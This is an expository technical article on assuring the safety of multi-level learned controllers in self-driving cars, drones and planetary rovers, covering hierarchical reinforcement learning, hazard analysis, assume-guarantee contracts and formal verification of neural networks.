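# Safety assurance for learned multi-level controllers in self-driving cars, drones and planetary rovers

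## How learned controllers are stacked, and what has to be shown before they drive

A learned multi-level controller divides the driving or flying of a vehicle among several levels, at least one of which is trained from data. Each level has its own time scale and kind of output. A slow level might choose a route, a faster one a manoeuvre, and the fastest one a steering angle or motor speed. Some self-driving cars and aerial drones already use such controllers. Planetary rovers mostly do not yet, although Anthropic's language model Claude has planned drives that a NASA rover carried out on Mars.

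Dividing a controller into levels makes it both easier and harder to decide whether a vehicle is safe enough to release. Engineers can write requirements for each level, test it and replace it separately. But two levels that each pass their own tests may still fail together, for instance because their designers understood the signal between them differently.

### From a route to a steering angle

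*Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes the usual four levels of control for cars. The mission level takes a road map and a destination and returns a route as a series of waypoints. The manoeuvre level uses information about the surrounding traffic to choose an action, such as following the lane, yielding or changing lanes. The path level turns that action into a trajectory of positions, headings and speeds that the car can physically follow over the next few seconds. The tracking level compares the car's actual motion with the trajectory and sets steering and acceleration to reduce the difference.

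*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a version of Autoware, an open-source driving system, that follows the same order and has a manager that arbitrates among the planning modules. The terms vary more than the order does. In *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), "path planning" means choosing the whole route from origin to destination, which Autoware calls mission planning.

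The control levels work on time scales that differ by orders of magnitude. A mission planner may run once per trip, and again if a road closes. In the design that *Self-Driving Cars* (2019) describes, the manoeuvre level picks a target position and speed about five seconds ahead. Tracking has to run many times a second, and much faster on a multirotor drone, which tips over without correction. In PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, most motion-sensor drivers sample 1,000 times a second and publish 250 times a second, while the navigator runs much more slowly.

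*Beyond Planning* (2026) measured what happens in a car when a fast control level has to wait for a slow one. The driving loop ran 20 times a second, which left 50 milliseconds per cycle, and perception took about 16 of them. The experiment then slowed perception down. At five updates a second, driving performance collapsed when the car held its last command until the next one arrived. This is unsurprising, since a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers nearly three metres in a fifth of a second. The same network did almost as well as before once it had a fast path, a computation of under half a millisecond that kept producing fresh commands between perception updates.

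The interface between two levels is the set of signals one passes to the other, with their meaning and limits. Coordinates alone are not enough. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026) also recommends specifying reference frames, units, update rates, tolerances and failure conditions, because a tracking level that receives a path without timing cannot distinguish an acceptable tracking error from an outdated plan. A lower level should also report to the level above when a command is infeasible or progress has stopped.

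### How a level learns

Developers train levels in two main ways. In imitation learning, a training algorithm adjusts a network's internal numbers (its weights) until the network reproduces examples of good behaviour from a human driver or another controller. In reinforcement learning, the network acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for each step, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the reward over time. Both methods produce a policy, a rule that maps what the vehicle senses to what it does next.

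Reinforcement learning and imitation learning combine well. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) set out to train one policy that could fly almost any quadrotor. They simulated 1,000 quadrotors with different physical properties and used reinforcement learning to train a separate teacher policy for each. Then they trained a single student policy to imitate all 1,000 teachers. The student has only 2,084 weights and some memory of recent motion, which it uses to infer within milliseconds how the aircraft responds. It flew ten real quadrotors, weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, without retraining.

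RAPTOR fills one level. For a policy that chooses among other policies, the standard mathematics is the options framework, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, built to let a learning system reason about actions that last. An option is a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$:

- $I$ is the start set, the states in which the option may begin;
- $\pi(s,a)$ is the option's policy, the probability of taking low-level action $a$ in state $s$;
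- $\beta(s)$ is the stopping rule, the probability that the option ends on arriving in state $s$.

A lane change to the left is an example of an option. Its start set contains the states in which a left lane exists and has a large enough gap. Its policy sets steering and acceleration ten times a second. Its stopping rule ends the option when the car is centred in the new lane, when another vehicle moves into the gap, or after six seconds. A rule that depends only on the present state cannot enforce this time limit, so Sutton and colleagues also allow rules that depend on everything since the option began. A higher-level policy selects the option, then selects another when it ends.

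The higher level learns the value of starting option $o$ in state $s$ from this relation:

$$Q(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s_k, o')\right]$$

Here $k$ is the number of steps the option lasted, $r_1$ to $r_k$ are the rewards received during those steps, $s_k$ is the state in which the option ended, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The higher level receives no information about what happened inside the option except this sum. If the car missed a cyclist by a few centimetres and the reward had no term for that, the near miss does not affect the higher level.

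An option can also end in a state from which no other option can start. Suppose another car enters the gap when the lane change is half done. The option ends, and the higher level must choose an option whose start set includes a car straddling two lanes. If there is none, the controller has no defined behaviour while the car is between lanes, and testing each option from its own start set would not have revealed the problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) points out that high-level decisions come at irregular intervals, because each waits for the previous option to stop. The stopping rule need not be an explicit condition written by an engineer; *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes learned distributions over duration among the choices for this rule.

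Sutton and colleagues prove nothing about safety, but they observe that under options, the action depends on the active option as well as the state. Two cars in the same position and traffic may therefore steer differently. If a recorder stores sensor readings and steering but not the active option, crash investigators will be missing part of the cause.

### Levels trained apart and levels trained together

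The simplest arrangement puts a trained manoeuvre level on top of a hand-written tracking controller. *Extensive Exploration in Complex Traffic Scenarios using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) acknowledges that model-based control at the bottom is light and robust, but says that a fixed lower level limits what the system can learn. A developer can also train low-level skills first, freeze them, and then train a higher level to choose among them. A third option is to train both levels at once.

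In *Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the two levels jointly for highway driving. At least once a second, the high level picks a lane and a target point in it, and a formula turns this choice into a smooth curve. Every tenth of a second, the low level takes the curve as part of its input and picks a steering angle and an acceleration. The high level's reward is the average of the rewards the low level earned while following the curve. If the car crashes or leaves the road, the high level receives a fixed penalty instead.

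Even this design needed a fix to the interface between levels. Once the car crosses the lane marking, the correct instruction changes from "lane left" to "keep lane", even though the original instruction's one-second interval has not ended. A low-level controller still following the old instruction would steer toward yet another lane. To prevent this, Jin and colleagues recompute the curve relative to the car at every short step.

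In simulated traffic, their full system had a collision rate of 0.03% and drove at 12.6 metres a second. With a trained high level over a hand-written controller, the figures were 0.33% and 10.4 metres a second. A policy with no levels had the lowest collision rate, 0.01%, but was also the slowest, at 8.9 metres a second. Jin and colleagues set that policy aside as over-conservative, which is fair when comparing driving quality, but a safety assessor would still want to consider it. The tests covered 100 episodes of at most 100 seconds in each of two settings. That is under three hours of driving per setting, far too little to establish how often rare crashes happen.

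Joint training also teaches the high level to issue commands that work with one particular low level, including its quirks. If that low level is replaced, even with a better one, the old test results for the high level no longer apply, although the high level itself hasn't changed. When the low level is a hand-written controller, an engineer at least has a specification to compare the replacement against.

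### Two present designs

In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025), the American robotaxi company Waymo described its current architecture, which has a fast part and a slow part. The fast part, the Sensor Fusion Encoder, merges camera, lidar and radar data over time into objects, their attributes, and embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns in training. The slow part is a vision-language model, a network that handles images and text together, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned on driving. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead, where the lane may be physically clear but the model can contribute a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route. Both parts feed a World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory.

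Waymo's fast and slow parts sit side by side, whereas the textbook stack has one above the other. Everything from the sensors to the proposed trajectory is learned, and a separate layer validates the trajectory on board. Training signals flow back through the whole system, so the levels are trained together. Waymo argues that the structured outputs, such as the list of objects, still permit checks while the car drives. These checks are limited because the decoder also receives the embeddings, which can carry information that the object list lacks. A correct list therefore doesn't prove that the trajectory followed from it. The full models are too big for a car, so Waymo trains smaller student models to drive in their place, and evidence about the full models must still be shown to apply to the students.

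The drone stack in *VLN on the Fly* (Tayar, Tommaselli and colleagues, September 2026) keeps its levels much more separate. It has a quadrotor find an object in five steps from an instruction such as "go to the trash bin".

1. Once every two seconds, a small vision-language model looks at the camera image and names one of nine regions in which it sees the target, or reports that the target is not visible.
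2. A depth camera supplies the median distance in that region, and ordinary geometry turns region and distance into a point in space.
3. A rule-based supervisor accepts the point only if it lies inside a preset box and three consecutive answers agree, each with enough confidence.
4. EGO-Planner, a conventional path planner, computes a smooth trajectory around obstacles and samples it into position setpoints.
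5. RAPTOR, the policy with 2,084 weights, turns each setpoint into motor commands.

Only the first and last steps are learned. The drone reached its target in 13 of 15 flights. In the other two, it approached the right object but stopped short after losing sight of it. With so few flights, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 62% to 96%. In six further flights among obstacles, the drone succeeded three times and narrowly missed the target radius once. In the other two, the supervisor never released a goal and the drone executed no trajectory, which is the right way for such a check to fail. All the flights were in one room, at a nearly fixed altitude, with an external motion-capture system supplying the drone's position.

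The supervisor's rule of three can miss errors that the model repeats. Tayar and colleagues replayed recorded camera frames through the model and changed only the name of the object it had to find. One of the three objects was not there. For that object, the model correctly reported "not visible" 66% of the time, but when it did name a region, it named the centre in 79% of cases. An error that consistent can occur three times in a row. The rule filters out brief changes in the model's answer and the box filters out absurd distances, but neither stops a repeated wrong answer that falls inside the box.

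*Physical AI* argues that a learned policy's position in the stack determines how serious its errors are, because planning and constrained control can still check a high-level proposal, while a policy that directly commands the actuators leaves little room for correction. RAPTOR commands the actuators directly. In *LiteVLA-H*, Williams, Gupta and colleagues (2026) instead put a conventional autopilot beneath their drone's learned model. The model issues guidance about 20 times a second, and the autopilot keeps the aircraft stable.

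LiteVLA-H uses one model of 256 million weights to work at two time scales. The model produces either a short action in 51 milliseconds or a sentence describing the scene in about 150, and the scheduler gives actions priority. Processing the image and prompt takes 48 of the 51 milliseconds, so a shorter output would hardly reduce the delay. Because the action and the description come from the same weights, an obstacle that the network misses can be absent from both, so the description does not give an operator an independent check on the action.

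The levels may also run on different machines. *QuadAgent* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) runs a language-model planner on a ground station and a learned obstacle-avoidance policy on the drone, where the policy updates 30 times a second. The drone can therefore keep avoiding obstacles while it waits for the planner.

### Three vehicles, three kinds of risk

The same stack needs a different argument in each vehicle.

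| | Self-driving car | Aerial drone | Planetary rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be harmed | Passengers, pedestrians, other road users | People below, other aircraft | Nobody on site; the mission itself |
| Is there a safe stop? | Usually, though a car halted in a live lane is a hazard | Not in the air; it must hover on a draining battery or land | Usually; it can stand still and wait |
| Communication delay, one way | A fraction of a second | Short on a direct radio link, which can drop | About 3 to 22 minutes to Mars |
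| Chance of repair | Good, within hours | Good after a landing, poor after a crash | None by hand; software updates only |
| Who gives permission | National and state authorities, with UN rules from 2026 | The civil aviation authority | The space agency running the mission |

A short delay does not make a remote human a reliable safeguard. In *Advice, Not Control*, Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to remote assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those abroad, and stresses that the car can reject their advice. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven operators in 2026, found that delays varied between companies. Every company claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the senator's office replied that a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this. Operators on Earth cannot help a Mars rover with a hazard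 that develops in seconds, because the hazard is over before any signal reaches them.

### What has to be shown

Engineers and regulators divide the work of showing that a vehicle is safe into several tasks, including verification and validation, which are easy to confuse. Verification means showing that a component or system meets its written requirements. Validation means showing that the requirements, and the finished system, are right for the real use. Suppose a drone is required to stay within two metres of its planned path in winds of up to ten metres a second. Flight tests and calculations can verify that it does. Validation covers whether two metres is close enough between apartment blocks, and whether the wind there stays below ten metres a second.

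Both depend on the operating domain, meaning the roads, weather, airspace or terrain for which the vehicle is approved (standards call this the "operational design domain"). The results for VLN on the Fly, for example, support a domain of roughly one room. Certification is a formal decision by an authority or accredited body that a product meets stated requirements.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. The UN rules for driverless cars, adopted on 24 June 2026 according to Connected Automated Driving, are based on this approach. They also require the car to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026), which no single test of a steering controller could show.

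For hand-written software, much of the evidence comes from tracing each requirement to the lines of code that implement it and the tests that exercise them, and each line back to a requirement. For example, a requirement might be to brake if the time to collision falls below two seconds. A programmer writes a few lines that compute the time, compare it with two seconds and command the brakes, and a reviewer can follow the link in both directions. Any line that can't be traced to a requirement is a defect, or at least needs explaining.

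In a trained network, a requirement can't be traced to the specific weights that implement it. Eschmann and colleagues never trained RAPTOR to estimate an aircraft's mass or thrust. Whatever the network infers about them is spread across its weights, and no particular group of weights limits the tilt. Training also doesn't enforce requirements as hard constraints. The reward that Jin and colleagues used subtracts ten points for a collision, but it also includes terms for speed and smooth steering, so a policy that scores well on average can still drive into another car in some states.

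A reviewer can trace a learned controller's training data, reward, simulator, and the permitted range of each input and output. A reviewer can also measure whether a drone's tilt stays under 35 degrees, even though nobody can identify the weights that would keep it there. Requirements therefore fit most naturally at the interfaces, where the signals have units and limits.

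## From vehicle hazards to requirements on each level

Engineers derive the limits for these signals by working backwards from accidents. If a car hits a pedestrian while turning right, for example, the hazard is the state just before the accident, when the car is about to enter a crossing that a pedestrian is using and is too close to stop. A hazard analysis lists the ways a vehicle can get into such a state, and each leads to a requirement on some level of the controller.

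### Unsafe commands and broken parts

Older methods of hazard analysis, such as failure modes and effects analysis, examine the parts one at a time. Engineers ask what happens if a camera goes dark or a brake line leaks. This works well for hardware, but it tends to miss accidents in which nothing breaks. Suppose the perception level reports every pedestrian's speed as zero for the first half-second because it has no measurement yet, and the manoeuvre level takes zero to mean that the person is waiting at the kerb. When a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the car turns because the reported speed is zero, even though both levels would pass their own tests.

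Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find such cases. Engineers name the losses and hazards, then draw the vehicle as a set of controllers that send commands down and receive feedback from below. They ask of every command how it could lead to the hazard. STPA offers four possibilities, which might look like this for the turning car:

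| How the command is unsafe | Example | Requirement that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The manoeuvre level does not send "yield" for a pedestrian whose speed is unknown | Perception marks unmeasured speeds as unknown, and the manoeuvre level yields to them |
| Given when it causes harm | The manoeuvre level sends "proceed" while a van hides half the crossing | "Proceed" requires a view of the whole crossing |
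| Too early, too late or out of order | The path level delivers a stopping trajectory after the last point at which the car could stop | The new trajectory arrives within 0.1 seconds of "yield" |
| Ended too soon or kept up too long | The tracking level releases the brakes when the pedestrian vanishes from one camera frame | Braking continues until the manoeuvre level cancels "yield" |

Finally, engineers describe scenarios that could lead to each unsafe command. For a learned level, these have to include causes in training, such as a reward that penalises waiting or a data set with few pedestrians stepping out from behind vans. The table also changes with the vehicle, since a command to stop the motors would crash a drone in flight.

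Some requirements need numbers. Suppose the car turns at 5 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s², so it stops 3.1 metres after the brakes act. If half a second passes between the pedestrian coming into view and the brakes acting, the car travels another 2.5 metres, for a total of 5.6. Designers might allow 0.2 seconds for perception and 0.1 seconds each for the manoeuvre, path and tracking levels, which gives every team a figure to test against. If the manoeuvre team then switches to a vision-language model that takes 0.5 seconds, the car needs 7.6 metres to stop, or must turn at about 4 m/s to stop within the original 5.6. The other teams' tests wouldn't reveal this, because their components haven't changed.

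### Contracts between levels

Engineers can write such dependences down as contracts. A contract pairs what a component assumes about its inputs with what it guarantees if they hold. The simplest way to combine contracts is the assume-guarantee rule. If component $M_1$ satisfies property $P$ whenever assumption $A$ holds, and component $M_2$ guarantees $A$, then the two running together satisfy $P$:

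$$\frac{\langle A, M_1, P\rangle \qquad \langle \text{true}, M_2, A\rangle}{\langle \text{true}, M_1 \parallel M_2, P\rangle}$$

Here, "true" means that there is no assumption. The rule saves work because nobody has to examine every combination of the two components' states.

Suppose a car has to pass a parked van without touching it. The figures are illustrative.

- The tracking level keeps the car within 0.25 metres of the planned path, provided the path never requires more than 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration.
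- Localisation, the estimate of the car's own position, is wrong by at most 0.15 metres.
- The estimated position of the van's edge is also wrong by at most 0.15 metres.
- The path level plans at least 0.6 metres of clearance and stays below 3 m/s².

At worst, all three errors peak at once in the same direction and add up to 0.55 metres. That leaves a margin of 5 centimetres, so the contract holds. Treating the errors as independent and random would give about 0.33 metres, which might tempt designers to plan closer to the van. Planning closer would be justified only if the errors were independent, but one badly mounted camera could shift both the car's estimated position and the van's.

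Now the developers install a new path level. It still plans 0.6 metres of clearance, so it passes the old clearance test, but it sometimes plans a curvature of 0.04 per metre at 10 metres a second. Lateral acceleration is speed squared times curvature:

$$a = v^2\kappa = 10^2 \times 0.04 = 4\ \text{m/s}^2$$

The tracking level's guarantee no longer applies, even though the tracking level hasn't changed. The car may still pass the van safely, but there is no evidence on whether the tracker would cope well with 4 m/s² or drift by half a metre. The developers can limit the new path level so that it takes that curve at no more than 8.7 m/s, or they can test the tracker up to 4 m/s² and show that its error stays within 0.30 metres, the most that the clearance allows.

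The division into levels helps here only if someone wrote down the 3 m/s² limit. If the old path level just happened to stay within it, the limit isn't documented, and engineers may not notice the problem until a van gets scraped.

### When two levels rely on each other

In the clearance example, the path level relies on the tracker, but in many vehicles the tracker also relies on the path level. The tracker's error bound holds only if each new path begins close to the car. The path level may start new paths from the car's predicted position, which is accurate only if the tracking error is small.

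With such circular assumptions, verifying each level's contract separately can fail to show that any level's output will be within limits. Suppose each of two levels has a contract to keep its output within limits as long as the other level does. If both outputs are out of limits from the start, both levels satisfy their contracts, because neither assumption ever holds.

Induction over time can repair the argument. Both outputs must begin within limits, and each level's output at one step may depend on the other's output only at earlier steps. Any violation would then require an earlier one, so there can be no first violation. *A Hypergraph-based Formalization of Hierarchical Reactive Modules and a Compositional Verification Method* (Ishii, 2024) gives the condition for modules that run in rounds, which is that no signal may depend on itself through the other module within a single round.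 In one of its examples, a counter adds its input to a running total, and a delay module returns the total to the counter as input one round later. Because of this delay, the proof that the total is never negative can assume that the input never is, and the proof for the input can assume the same of the total.

Induction of this kind works for limits that must hold at every moment, but not for requirements that something eventually happen. Suppose the path level must release a path once the car is moving, and the tracker must move the car once it has a path. Both levels meet their requirements even if the car never moves. This deadlock would lose a rover a day of work, but it is a hazard for a car on a railway crossing.

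### Contracts for a neural network

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, proposed using contracts for vehicles that contain neural networks. Their example is a car that must come to rest within three seconds whenever the traffic light is red, though they note that a real requirement would also include a distance to the light. They split this property into two requirements. The first is that the braking system must stop the vehicle within three seconds of receiving the label "red", which conventional verification tools can check. The second is that the network must output "red" when the light is red, which is much harder to establish.

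The network's contract is based on groups of training inputs that lie close together and share a label, with a region drawn around each group. A solver then tries to prove that the network gives the same label everywhere in each region. The contract covers only the regions where the proof succeeds, so the car also needs a monitor that detects inputs outside them and triggers a fail-safe action.

Păsăreanu and colleagues use the traffic light only as a worked example. Their reported results come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones whose networks each have five numerical inputs and 300 hidden units. The solver proved 177 regions safe, though in 52 of them it could rule out only particular wrong answers. A network that reads a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million inputs instead of five. The requirement also concerns red lights, while a region contains only images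 that are numerically close to some training images, so a photograph of the same light in the rain may fall outside every region.

Five years later, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, approached the problem from the other side. They left the network out and computed what the rest of the vehicle needs from it. Their case was TaxiNet, a network that estimates from a camera image how far an aircraft is from the centre line of a taxiway and at what angle it is heading. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and 35 degrees of its direction. The method has five steps:

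1. Model the controller and the aircraft's motion as a machine with finitely many states, dividing position and heading into bands.
2. Check that the aircraft stays safe if every estimate is correct, which exposes errors that have nothing to do with perception.
3. Allow the estimates to take any value, however wrong, and mark the states in which the aircraft breaks a limit.
4. Work backwards from those states to find the estimates that lead to them.
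5. Remove those estimates. The sequences that remain form the assumption on perception.

The result is the weakest assumption about perception that keeps the modelled aircraft safe with this controller. If perception doesn't satisfy it, the aircraft can break a limit. The assumption is more lenient than requiring perception to be accurate. Suppose the aircraft is well to the right of the line and heading further right. In the coarsest model, perception can report nine combinations of position and heading, and three of them are acceptable. Two of the three are wrong, but all three make the controller steer left. A test that counts every misclassification as a failure would penalise harmless errors, and an average accuracy score would obscure the few harmful ones.

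The generated assumptions are small. In the coarsest model, an assumption of 7 states covers a controller and aircraft with 99 states. In the finest, 301 states cover 92,709, and the computation took about 80 seconds. But Păsăreanu and colleagues could not prove the second premise of the rule, that the camera and network satisfy the assumption, and they call such a proof infeasible. They use the assumption as a monitor instead. The monitor has to be stricter than the weakest assumption because in operation it receives only the estimates, not the aircraft's true position. In their probabilistic model, the monitored aircraft never broke a limit, but the probability that the monitor aborts approached one as runs got longer. It rose more slowly with a more accurate network.

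### Chaining learned skills

The same reasoning applies to levels that act one after another. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, worked with a simulated model of a small racing car that senses the walls with lidar. They divided its tracks into five kinds of segment: a straight, and left and right turns of 90 and 120 degrees. Each segment has an entry region and an exit region, which are ranges of position, heading and speed. Two statements then need proof:

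- From anywhere in the entry region, the car reaches the exit region without touching a wall.
- The exit region of every segment lies inside the entry region of every segment that may follow.

Together these cover tracks of any length that combine the five segments in any order. The design calls for one controller per segment, but Ivanov and colleagues needed to train only two, for the right turns. They mirrored these for left turns and reused the 90-degree controller on straights. For comparison, they trained single networks on one full track, and none completed a lap safely.

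Another network predicts from the lidar scan which segment the car is in, and the controller for that segment steers. The prediction is sometimes wrong when the car is far from a turn, so Ivanov and colleagues verified this network and the controllers together, rather than verifying each controller on the assumption that the prediction is correct. They used reachability tools, which compute every state the car could get into.

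The proof takes a lot of computation and covers a narrow range of conditions. The researchers split the entry region of each turn into 1,000 pieces, which took an average of 6 to 12 hours each, or roughly three to six days per turn on their 80-core machine. The entry region their algorithm found is 8 centimetres wide and spans about a third of a degree of heading, at a speed of exactly 2.4 metres a second. They enlarged it slightly for the proof. A car that enters a turn well outside that region may still get round, but the proof doesn't apply to it. The proof also doesn't cover other cars on the track.

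Where no proof is possible, a designer may settle for a probability of success. Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, divide a required probability among subtasks. Each subtask is an option in the sense of Sutton and colleagues, with a set of entry states, a set of exit states and a time limit. From every entry state, the policy for subtask $c$ must reach an exit state within the time limit with probability at least $p_c$. A theorem then gives a lower bound on the probability that the whole task succeeds, which for subtasks in a fixed sequence is the product of the $p_c$ values.

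Suppose a rover's drive consists of 20 subtasks, each with a success probability of at least 0.999:

$$0.999^{20} \approx 0.980$$

About one drive in fifty may fail. This could be tolerable for a rover if it then stops and waits for instructions. A self-driving car may get through 20 manoeuvres in a few minutes, and a failure can mean a collision. For a 0.999 probability of completing all 20, each manoeuvre would need a success probability of about 0.99995.

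The multiplication requires each subtask to end where the next may start, but the subtasks need not be independent. Suppose the engineers tested "cross the sand" from slopes of up to 15 degrees, and the preceding subtask sometimes leaves the rover on a 20-degree slope. The figure of 0.999 for the sand doesn't cover those steeper starts, so the product isn't valid. Neary and colleagues therefore require that the exit states of one subtask lie either entirely inside the entry states of another or entirely outside them.

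Their algorithm also sets the success rate required of each subtask. In a simulated labyrinth with a required success probability of 0.95, it first planned a short route through rooms containing lava. One of those rooms needed a success rate of 0.97, but its policy reached only 0.88 after the maximum training allowed. The algorithm then switched to a longer route without lava, trained the policies for it and met the requirement. A single network trained on the whole labyrinth needed about 30 million training steps, while the divided system needed fewer than 2 million. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because they had given the divided system its entry and exit states in advance.

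The theorem is sound, but it needs a bound for every entry state, and Neary and colleagues estimated each probability from 300 trial runs started at random entry states. A policy that always fails from one rare starting position could still score well. Even 300 successes in 300 runs support a success rate of only about 0.99 at 95% confidence, and twenty subtasks at 0.99 each give an overall success rate of 0.82. Showing a rate of 0.999 for a single subtask at the same confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

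The method has also run on hardware. In *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Neary, Ellis and colleagues trained policies in a fast simulation, tested them in a slower one that included the robot's full software, and then used them to drive a Warthog, an unmanned ground vehicle. The policy for one subtask missed its requirement in the real world. The team retrained only that policy, and the robot then completed its task consistently. Dividing a controller into levels is most useful in cases like this, because engineers can tell from the written entry and exit conditions which policy failed and what its replacement has to achieve.

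### What later work has added

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, combined the two lines of work. They divide a journey into stretches with different conditions, and measure the network's errors separately for each condition. If each stretch fails with probability at most $\epsilon$ and leaves the vehicle in the condition that the next stretch requires, then $k$ stretches fail with probability at most

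$$1-(1-\epsilon)^k$$

in whatever order the conditions occur. For TaxiNet, they separated bright images from dark ones. The network classified the aircraft's heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. Over two stretches of 20 time steps each, the worst-case probability of leaving the safe range was 0.03 in bright light and 0.55 in the dark. Pooling all the images gave 0.31, a figure that describes neither condition. Watson and colleagues warn against taking the absolute values literally, because their model of the aircraft is coarse. The bound also loosens quickly. With light and dark in any order, their value of $\epsilon$ was 0.306, so after five stretches the formula guarantees only that the failure probability is below 0.84.

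In *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) regard lower bounds on a probability as impractical for safety-critical uses, and look for certainty instead. They start from controllers that are already trained. In one example, a drone must deliver packages to two places in a fixed order without flying over three buildings. Their algorithm splits this task into steps of the form "reach this region while avoiding that one", and searches for a sequence of controllers that completes every step from every permitted starting point. An earlier version, *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (2022), required a known linear model of the aircraft. The newer one needs only a simulator and a limit on disturbances such as wind. That limit is the assumption in the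 contract, so the guarantee doesn't hold in stronger gusts. The search can also miss a valid sequence, so failing to find one doesn't show that the task is impossible.

Other researchers have applied the rule within a single network. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* splits the verification of one large network into a series of smaller problems, mainly because verifying the whole network at once takes too much memory. This may make it possible to verify larger networks, but someone still has to supply the property to prove.

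### Why "safe" is hard to specify

There is no agreed property that defines correct perception. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu noted in 2018 that there was no clear consensus on what it means, formally, for a learned component to be correct. A requirement such as "detect every pedestrian within 40 metres" is too imprecise to test as written, because the tester must decide whether it covers a child whose head shows above a parked car, or a person on an advertising poster. In practice, developers settle such questions by labelling images, so the data set, with its mistakes and omissions, becomes the specification.

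TaxiNet avoids the difficulty because its controller needs only two numbers, and a simulator supplies their true values, but a city street can't be described so briefly. Some requirements also can't be placed on perception. No camera can detect a pedestrian completely hidden behind a van, so the requirement has to move to the manoeuvre level, which must slow the car wherever its view is blocked.

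A planner that reasons in language is even harder to specify, because its output may have no units. A contract can limit a path in metres and seconds, but to check the instruction "wait for the pedestrian, then go when it is safe", a program would itself need a definition of what is safe at that junction. Designers can restrict the planner to a short list of answers, as Tayar and colleagues did for their drone, but software can then confirm only that an answer is on the list, not that it is right.

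Writing more rules helps up to a point, although a car can break even a rule that is explicit in traffic law, as Waymo's recall over stopped school buses showed. Waymo's burning vehicle is a harder case, because a contract about clearance and acceleration would permit the car to drive past the flames. Engineers could add requirements about fires, flooded underpasses and fallen power lines. But developers add a language model largely to handle situations that nobody has listed, and a list of requirements will omit those situations too.

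A more workable contract limits the model's authority. For instance, the model may request a lower speed or a different route, but may never relax a limit on speed or clearance that the levels below enforce. Engineers can verify this restriction with ordinary methods, and it protects the car from a bad suggestion. But if the model fails to recognise the fire and suggests nothing, the car can drive on without breaching any contract.

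## Proving properties of a learned controller

Even when engineers can write an exact contract for a learned level, they have to show that the network satisfies it. Tests show this only for the inputs tested. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated set, such as every combination of a distance from 10 to 50 metres and a speed up to 20 metres a second.

There are two separate properties to prove. The first is that the network's own output stays within given bounds for every input in the set. The second concerns the network and the vehicle running in a loop, where the network issues a command, the vehicle moves, and the network responds to the new situation. A steering network that never commands more than five degrees satisfies a bound on its output, but it will still steer the car off the road if it keeps commanding two degrees to the left.

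### Bounding the output of a network

Most of the networks that researchers try to verify consist of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a function, commonly ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The cheapest way to bound the output is interval arithmetic, which carries a range of possible values through the network unit by unit. It never misses a possible output, but the ranges can become much too wide. Take a tiny network that computes

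$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x)$$

for $x$ between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives each term the range 0 to 1, so it puts the difference anywhere from −1 to 1. It treats the two terms as if they could vary separately, although both depend on the same $x$.

Splitting the input range into smaller pieces tightens the bounds on $y$. If $x$ lies between 0 and 0.5, each term does too, so $y$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The other half of the input range gives the same bounds on $y$, and ten equal pieces narrow them to ±0.1. But splitting each of five inputs into ten pieces would make 100,000 boxes, so practical verifiers also need tighter bounds on each box.

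Linear bound propagation gets them by carrying formulas in $x$ through the network instead of plain ranges. Between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) equals $x$, so $y = x - x = 0$ at once. The harder case is $x$ between −1 and 1, because ReLU bends at zero and no single straight line describes it. Two lines can enclose it, though:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}x \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(x) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}(x+1)$$

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one shows that $y$ is at most ½, and by symmetry at least −½. Interval arithmetic would give ±1. The lower line is valid with any slope from 0 to 1, but a slope of 0 would have given a bound of 1, so modern verifiers search for the slopes that give the tightest bounds.

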